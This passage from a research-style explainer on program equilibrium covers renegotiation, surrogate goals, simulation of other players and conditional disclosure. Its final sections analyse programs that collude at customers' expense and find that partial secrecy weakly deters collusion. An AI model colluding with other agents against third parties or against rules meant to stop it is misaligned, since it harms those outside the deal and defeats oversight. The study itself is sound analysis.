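| Game | Result of failure | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bargaining with two deals | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the bargaining example, player 1 is guaranteed no more than they would get without a deal, although all four of the usual bargaining solutions would give them at least 3.33. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player exploits the other in some of the efficient outcomes, so each player is guaranteed less than they could secure by defecting.

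The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender. If a crash in Chicken had a payoff of −100 for each driver, renegotiation would give drivers who had both committed to going straight 1 each instead. Macé and colleagues draw the same conclusion about mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather accept any demand than be annihilated, renegotiation prevents annihilation, but it does not ensure a fair division.

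Without further assumptions, no higher guarantee is possible, because a player may expect the other to make nearly all the concessions. In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1 is almost certain that player 2 will accept 1.01, leaving 2.99 for player 1. Player 1 then has no reason to accept any outcome that gives player 2 more than 1.01. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, the best outcome that both will accept is (1.01, 1.01). They lose almost half of the available payoff even though both are willing to renegotiate.

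More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of rounds, players may improve the outcome in every round and still end up arbitrarily close to the Pareto meet minimum. This happens when each player makes a small concession in every round while waiting for the other to make a large one.

### A fallback that invites harder bargaining

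The assumption that nobody becomes less accommodating is harder to defend than it first appears. Suppose player 2 expects that player 1 will certainly agree to a coin toss worth (2, 2), and will also agree to (1, 3) with probability *r*. Player 2 can accept the coin toss and get 2, or insist on (1, 3). If failure leaves both players with 0, insisting gives player 2 an average of 3*r*, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is above 2/3. If player 1 offers to fall back to (1, 1), insisting gives

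3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*,

which is more than 2 whenever *r* is above 1/2. At *r* = 0.6, the fallback makes player 2 refuse the coin toss. A player 1 who won't accept (1, 3) then gets 1 instead of 2, and would have done better not to offer the fallback.

DiGiovanni's agenda says that the set-based program, Algorithm 2 in the paper, needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally to any program of its kind, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with this objection. In *Update for readers*, a note added to the online version of the article by Macé and colleagues, one of the paper's authors accepts that the original argument is "pretty questionable". A July 2026 revision also changed the description of the assumptions about beliefs from "mild" to "arguably strong".

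The proposed repair makes the fallback conditional. Player 1 would offer (1, 1) only if player 2's program bargains no harder with players who offer this fallback than with players who don't. Player 2 would then lose the fallback by insisting on (1, 3), so it would again prefer the coin toss at *r* = 0.6. This looks promising, but nobody has yet published a proof that it works.

A conditional offer also does not deter players who refuse to renegotiate, since they have no fallback to lose. They may still demand more from anyone whose program renegotiates, perhaps because they look at broad categories, such as whether a program renegotiates, and not at the details of its code. DiGiovanni lists this as an open problem for the assumptions about beliefs.

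### Higher demands from the start

The availability of a fallback may also affect which default programs the players choose. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will yield in the Scheduling Game with probability 0.2 and otherwise be stubborn. Without renegotiation, "always Slot 1" earns 0.6 on average and "always Slot 2" earns 1, so player 1 gives way. If both programs turn missed meetings into meetings at Slot 3, "always Slot 1" earns

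3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4,

so player 1 now prefers to be stubborn. If player 2 is stubborn too, the result changes from (1, 3) to (1, 1), and player 2 loses 2 units. Renegotiation is still an SPI, because it improves the outcome for any given pair of defaults. Player 2 loses because player 1 chose a different default.

Players may therefore agree to an SPI only if it doesn't raise the other side's demands. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition:

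- Participation independence: a player makes the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: a player makes the same demands as if they had known in advance that the other player would not take part.

Player 1's program satisfies participation independence, since its default is "always Slot 1" whether or not player 2's program renegotiates. It violates foreknowledge independence, because player 1 would have chosen Slot 2 if they had known there would be no fallback. If player 2 turns out to be unwilling to renegotiate, this violation leaves both players with 0 instead of 1 and 3.

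In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each player prefer an SPI. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too, but DiGiovanni considers the argument for it less clear. If it does matter, agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before deciding what to demand. An agent that only expects its successor to have a surrogate goal can demand more, knowing that any threats will target something it doesn't care about, whereas an agent that already has the goal treats threats against that goal as real losses and so has a reason to limit its demands.

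### Moving first and checking promises

The results assume that players choose their programs simultaneously, so one player's refusal to renegotiate cannot affect what another demands. In the last example, if player 2 refused, the payoffs would fall from (1, 1) to (0, 0). But if player 2 could announce the refusal first, player 1 would choose Slot 2 and player 2 would get 3. Renegotiation therefore doesn't remove the incentive to commit first, which drives commitment races. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without simultaneous choice, but says it still needs checking.

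Even when players choose simultaneously, each may regard their own choice as evidence about the other's, for instance if they reason in similar ways. Macé and colleagues therefore also assume that players either consider such evidence negligible or ignore it.

Players also need to know how the other program would have behaved if theirs had not renegotiated. Otherwise they cannot tell whether offering an improvement has made the other side more aggressive. In a program game they can find out by reading the code, but in other settings this may be hard to verify. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make it easier. If an agent delegates all its bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, the others may only need to verify that the successor has that goal.

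*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies SPIs based on promises that can be verified after the fact. DiGiovanni's agenda describes one version of this approach, in which the players play a separate "token game" and use its result to decide the outcome of the real one. For example, two sides could simulate a war instead of fighting it, and a side that lost the simulation but kept the territory would have visibly broken its promise.

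## Games in which reading code does not help, or does harm

Bargaining rules and renegotiation help players divide the gain from reading code, but some games offer no such gain, and in others reading code leaves the players worse off. Reading code never destroys an equilibrium of the base game, however, as long as programs can make random draws that nobody else can predict. The players can submit constant programs, which ignore what they read and play the equilibrium strategies, randomising if necessary. No player gains by switching programs, because the other programs do not respond. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for two players and unrandomised actions, however much or little the programs can see. They also prove the converse, that constant programs form an equilibrium only if their actions form one in the base game.

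Harm can still arise if the players reach a new, worse equilibrium, or if only some of them can read the others' code.

### Nothing to gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. If player 1's minimax value is *v*, player 2's is −*v*, and only the payoffs (*v*, −*v*) give both players at least that much. Every program equilibrium therefore has the same payoffs as the equilibria of the base game.

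Reading code is also useless if the players would reach the best outcome without it. Suppose each of two players can either work, which earns 2 for the worker and 1 for the other player, or idle, which earns nothing for either. Each player does better by working, whatever the other does. If both work, each gets 3, the most either can get in this game.

Programs can only make this worse. Suppose both players submit the same program, which works with probability 3/4 if the other program's text matches its own and always idles if it doesn't. Each player's expected payoff is 2.25. A player who submits anything else faces an idle opponent and gets at most 2, so this is a program equilibrium, even though both players would prefer that they both work all the time.

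### Losing the power to surprise

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. A player can do this by tossing a coin, and in the ordinary game it doesn't matter when. But if the players submit programs that can read each other, a player who tosses the coin first and then submits "always heads" reveals the result to anyone who reads the code. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about rock-paper-scissors. Reading a program that chooses each move with probability 1/3 doesn't help the opponent, but if its owner has instead picked at random between a rock program, a paper program and a scissors program, reading the submitted program reveals the move.

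Modal agents, which act on what they can prove about each other, cannot toss a coin after submission if they have to output definite actions. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* proves that matching pennies then has no equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. Whatever one player's probabilities, the other has an agent that wins almost every time:

1. Modal agents can be listed one after another, so a finite set of them accounts for nearly all of the probability, say 99%.
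2. In the step method, an agent's action depends on finitely many claims of provability, each of which can change only once, so the action eventually settles.
3. The other player uses an agent that, at each step, plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's action at the previous step. Once the opponent settles, this agent wins.
4. An agent that kept adjusting forever would not be a modal agent, but one that stops after some fixed number of steps is. If that number is large enough for every agent in the finite set to settle, it beats them all.

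Suppose player 2's agent plays heads if it can prove that player 1 plays tails, and otherwise plays tails. Player 1's agent starts with heads and then copies player 2's previous action:

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 and later | tails | tails |

The coins match, so player 1 wins. Either player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like against any fixed strategy, so in an equilibrium both would have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

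Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting players to a finite list of programs. Nash's existence theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which the players randomise over the list. But with modal agents, some agent outside the list always beats every agent on it. The simplest fix is to let each agent randomise its own action, since an agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent that cannot predict the toss.

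### Two pirates against a third

The same post describes a game in which three pirates divide ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise the coins go overboard.

This game has no strong equilibrium, meaning one where no group of players can all gain by switching together. If pirate 3 expects any coins, pirates 1 and 2 expect fewer than ten between them, and both can do better by agreeing to leave pirate 3 with nothing. If nobody expects any coins, any two pirates can gain by splitting the treasure. Programs don't prevent this, because two pirates can submit programs that propose the agreed division whatever the third program contains. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the players can't both gain by switching away from a cooperative program equilibrium, because no outcome is better for both than mutual cooperation.

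The post suggests that expecting programs to solve this problem may be unfair. Alliances cause the same trouble without programs, as in the earlier game where any two of three players could win $300. But reading code can make it easier to choose a victim. Suppose all three pirates submit constant programs that propose 4, 3 and 3 coins. A pirate who submits a different program loses nothing, because the other two votes are enough. Now suppose they all submit a program that proposes this division if all three texts match, but splits the coins equally between the other two if one text differs. This is also an equilibrium, but a pirate who renames a variable now gets nothing, and both of the others gain from the mistake.

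### When only one player can read

In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. The simulator then makes the best reply. In their main example, Alice considers letting a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000 with an AI assistant. Bobble can instruct the assistant to cooperate or to steal the money. Simulating the assistant costs Alice 7, and all payoffs are in thousands of dollars:

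| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out and both get nothing. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice expects 16.25 and Bobble 25. Bobble cannot always cooperate in equilibrium, because Alice would then trust blindly to save the 7, and Bobble would do better to defect. Walking out is still an equilibrium, so simulation makes the better outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

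If simulation costs Alice *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 20, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100 and Alice's payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*. Alice simulates 5/6 of the time at every cost in this range, because only that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the cost does not affect Bobble's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for all games in which a binding promise by the simulated player would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the base game. Except in some games with ties between best replies, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both. Other games turn out differently. The table compares payoffs without simulation to those in an equilibrium where simulation costs almost nothing, with the simulator's payoff first:

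| Game | Without simulation | With cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Joint project | 100, 100 | no project |

In the guessing game, both players choose one of ten numbers. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. Without simulation, the other player can choose at random and win nine times out of ten, but the simulation predicts even a random choice. The original equilibrium therefore holds only if simulation costs at least 1.8, the value of the information to the simulator. In every zero-sum game, simulation of this kind can help only the simulator and harm only the simulated player.

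In the commitment game, simulation harms the player who uses it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simulator chooses the row. The other player does better with Left in either row, so without simulation the simulator picks Down and gets 2. But a player who expects to be simulated can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will reply with Up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. If simulation costs 0.2, in the new equilibrium the simulator chooses Up half the time and simulates half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.9. Deciding in advance not to simulate doesn't help, because the other player can't see that decision. The old equilibrium also survives unless simulation is subsidised. Similarly, a player who expects to be simulated in Chicken can go straight, knowing that the simulator will swerve.

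In the joint project game, player 1's ability to simulate player 2 harms both players. Player 1 proposes a business that earns each of them 100, and player 2 then protects their own share with a four-letter password. If player 1 guesses the password, player 1 gets 200 and player 2 gets −10. If player 1 guesses wrong, they go to prison and get −999, while player 2 gets 123. With 456,976 possible passwords, player 1 would never guess. But if simulation reveals the password and costs less than 100, player 1 gains by stealing the money. Player 2 expects this and refuses to join the project.

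In both examples where reading code does harm, only one player can read the other's program. If player 2 could also read player 1's program, player 2 could check it for any attempt to learn the password and join the project only if there was none. Likewise, if the other player in the commitment game could read the row player's program, the row player could submit one that always plays Down, and the other player would see this and choose Left.

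Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both players profit only if simulation has an intermediate cost, so making it free or impossible is not always best. The game is unfair to the simulator if they never simulate and to the other player if they always do, and either player can opt out. The approach also depends on simulating the program the other player actually uses. That player may hand over fake source code or change the program after sharing it.

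### Reading the odds but not the draw

In the later paper by Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator learns the other program's probabilities but not its actual random choice. Every equilibrium of the base game is then still an equilibrium when simulation is allowed. If a player submits one program that randomises as the equilibrium requires, an opponent who simulates it gives up some payoff and learns only what they already expected.

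This kind of simulation is less useful for building trust. Suppose Alice can lend Bob money or walk out, with these payoffs in thousands of dollars (Alice's first):

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Bob defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If partial trust is not an option and simulation costs 2, Bob can profit by changing a program that always cooperates into one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice still expects 18.8 from trusting it, so she won't walk out after reading the code. Bob can keep lowering the rate until the program cooperates only 5/6 of the time, when Alice's expected payoff from trust falls to 0. She then cannot recover the cost of simulation, so she stops simulating, and the players are back where they started.

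When Alice can also trust partially, Bob can't lower his program's probability of cooperating as far. If it cooperates less than 15/17 of the time, about 88%, Alice's best reply changes from full to partial trust, and Bob's payoff drops from 29.4 to 11.8. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% program most of the time, but with probability 0.08 he submits one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. Her expected payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out.

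The version without partial trust is difficult because Alice always makes the best reply to whatever she reads. In a program game, she could instead submit a program that trusts only programs certain to cooperate. Bob would then lose everything by lowering his probability of cooperating to 99%. Reading the other player's code is therefore worth more to a player who can also commit to a response.

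Players can also benefit when a simulation can't predict random draws. In the joint project, such a simulation would reveal only that player 2 chooses a password at random, so the money would be safe and the project could go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, this weaker simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, while perfect simulation does not.

### What the code does not contain

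A program's code may not reveal everything its owner knows. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out that work on program equilibrium had largely neglected the losses that private information can cause. They study devices that disclose or withhold this information depending on the other players' devices.

A dispute over territory shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 if they fight. Player 2 is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. Only player 2 knows which. War is worth 70 to a strong player 2 and 10 to a weak one. If player 1 offers 70, player 2 always accepts, and player 1 keeps 30. If player 1 offers 10, a weak player 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so player 1 gets 90 or 10, an average of 50. Player 1 therefore offers 10,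 and half the time they fight a war both would have preferred to avoid.

Suppose a strong player 2 can allow an inspection, but the inspection also exposes gaps in its defences and cuts its chance of winning to 60%. Player 1 could then offer only 50 and have it accepted, so player 2 would rather hide its strength and fight. Player 2's program can solve this by allowing the inspection only if player 1's program is certain to offer 75 to a strong opponent. The players then avoid a fight, a strong player 2 gets 75 instead of 70, and player 1 averages 57.5 instead of 50.

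DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with such devices, giving conditions under which players can reach outcomes that are efficient given everyone's actual private information, without a mediator. They also construct programs that approximately reproduce this model's equilibria, in the sense that no player can gain more than a small amount by switching.

Disclosure can still make some players worse off. Suppose player 2 is strong 80% of the time. Without disclosure, player 1 does best to offer 70 to everyone, so there is no war to prevent. If strong players can disclose their strength for an offer of 75, player 1 can offer 10 to everyone else. A weak player 2 then gets 10 instead of 70. Even before learning whether it is strong or weak, player 2 expects 62 instead of 70.

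### Cooperation at someone else's expense

An outcome that is efficient for the players may be bad for everybody else. Suppose two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If they cooperate by keeping prices high, they gain 4 between them. If their customers lose 5, the firms and customers together are worse off by 1.

Treating the customers as a third player does not protect them. They have no action that affects the result, so their minimax value is the worst the firms can do to them. High prices are therefore individually rational for everyone in the sense of the folk theorem. Cartel members normally find it hard to enforce an illegal agreement because they can't take each other to court. Programs that read each other could enforce it without a court or repeated dealings.

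Duclaux and colleagues count cooperation as collusion if the players coordinate on an outcome that they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the rules. If each player is tempted to report the other, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and mutual cooperation is the collusive outcome, as when both suspects in the original story stay silent.

### Seeing only part of a program

If programs need to read each other to collude, a rule designer might prevent collusion by limiting what they can see. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. Transparency *t* measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's program the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

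Each program that responds to its opponent has a caution level α. It works out which of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α. It can therefore be exploited even if it searches for proofs. With α = 0.8, a program that assigns 80% probability to cooperative opponents and 20% to DefectBot cooperates, even if it is facing DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs, including DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the opponent cooperates. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when one player exploited the other. They found three groups of equilibria when the programs were fully transparent. In the first, the players always cooperate. The second is a single equilibrium in which they randomise over programs, mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18,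 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. In the third, they always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs become more common, every simulated population of the original eight programs reached full cooperation under full transparency. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. If those outcomes are the opposite of what was assumed, the figure for the eight programs is 95.9%.

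Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues tested beliefs based on similarity of behaviour and beliefs based on similarity of source code. With behavioural beliefs and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency *t* = 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At *t* = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold is lower for less cautious programs, and at α = 0.5 it falls to 0.14 for behavioural beliefs and 0.07 for source-code beliefs. At α = 1, programs cooperate only with full transparency. Below the threshold, populations almost always end in mutual defection, although at a few low levels of transparency they cycle without settling.

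These results come from one small library of programs and one set of payoffs, and rely on the same assumption about the unsolved pairings. With the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also do not prove that greater transparency always supports more cooperation. Transparency helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes what they read, which may change what they do. Still, the thresholds suggest that partial secrecy may be a weak defence against collusion. If programs are willing to cooperate at even odds, the designer has to hide about nine tenths of the information that would identify them.
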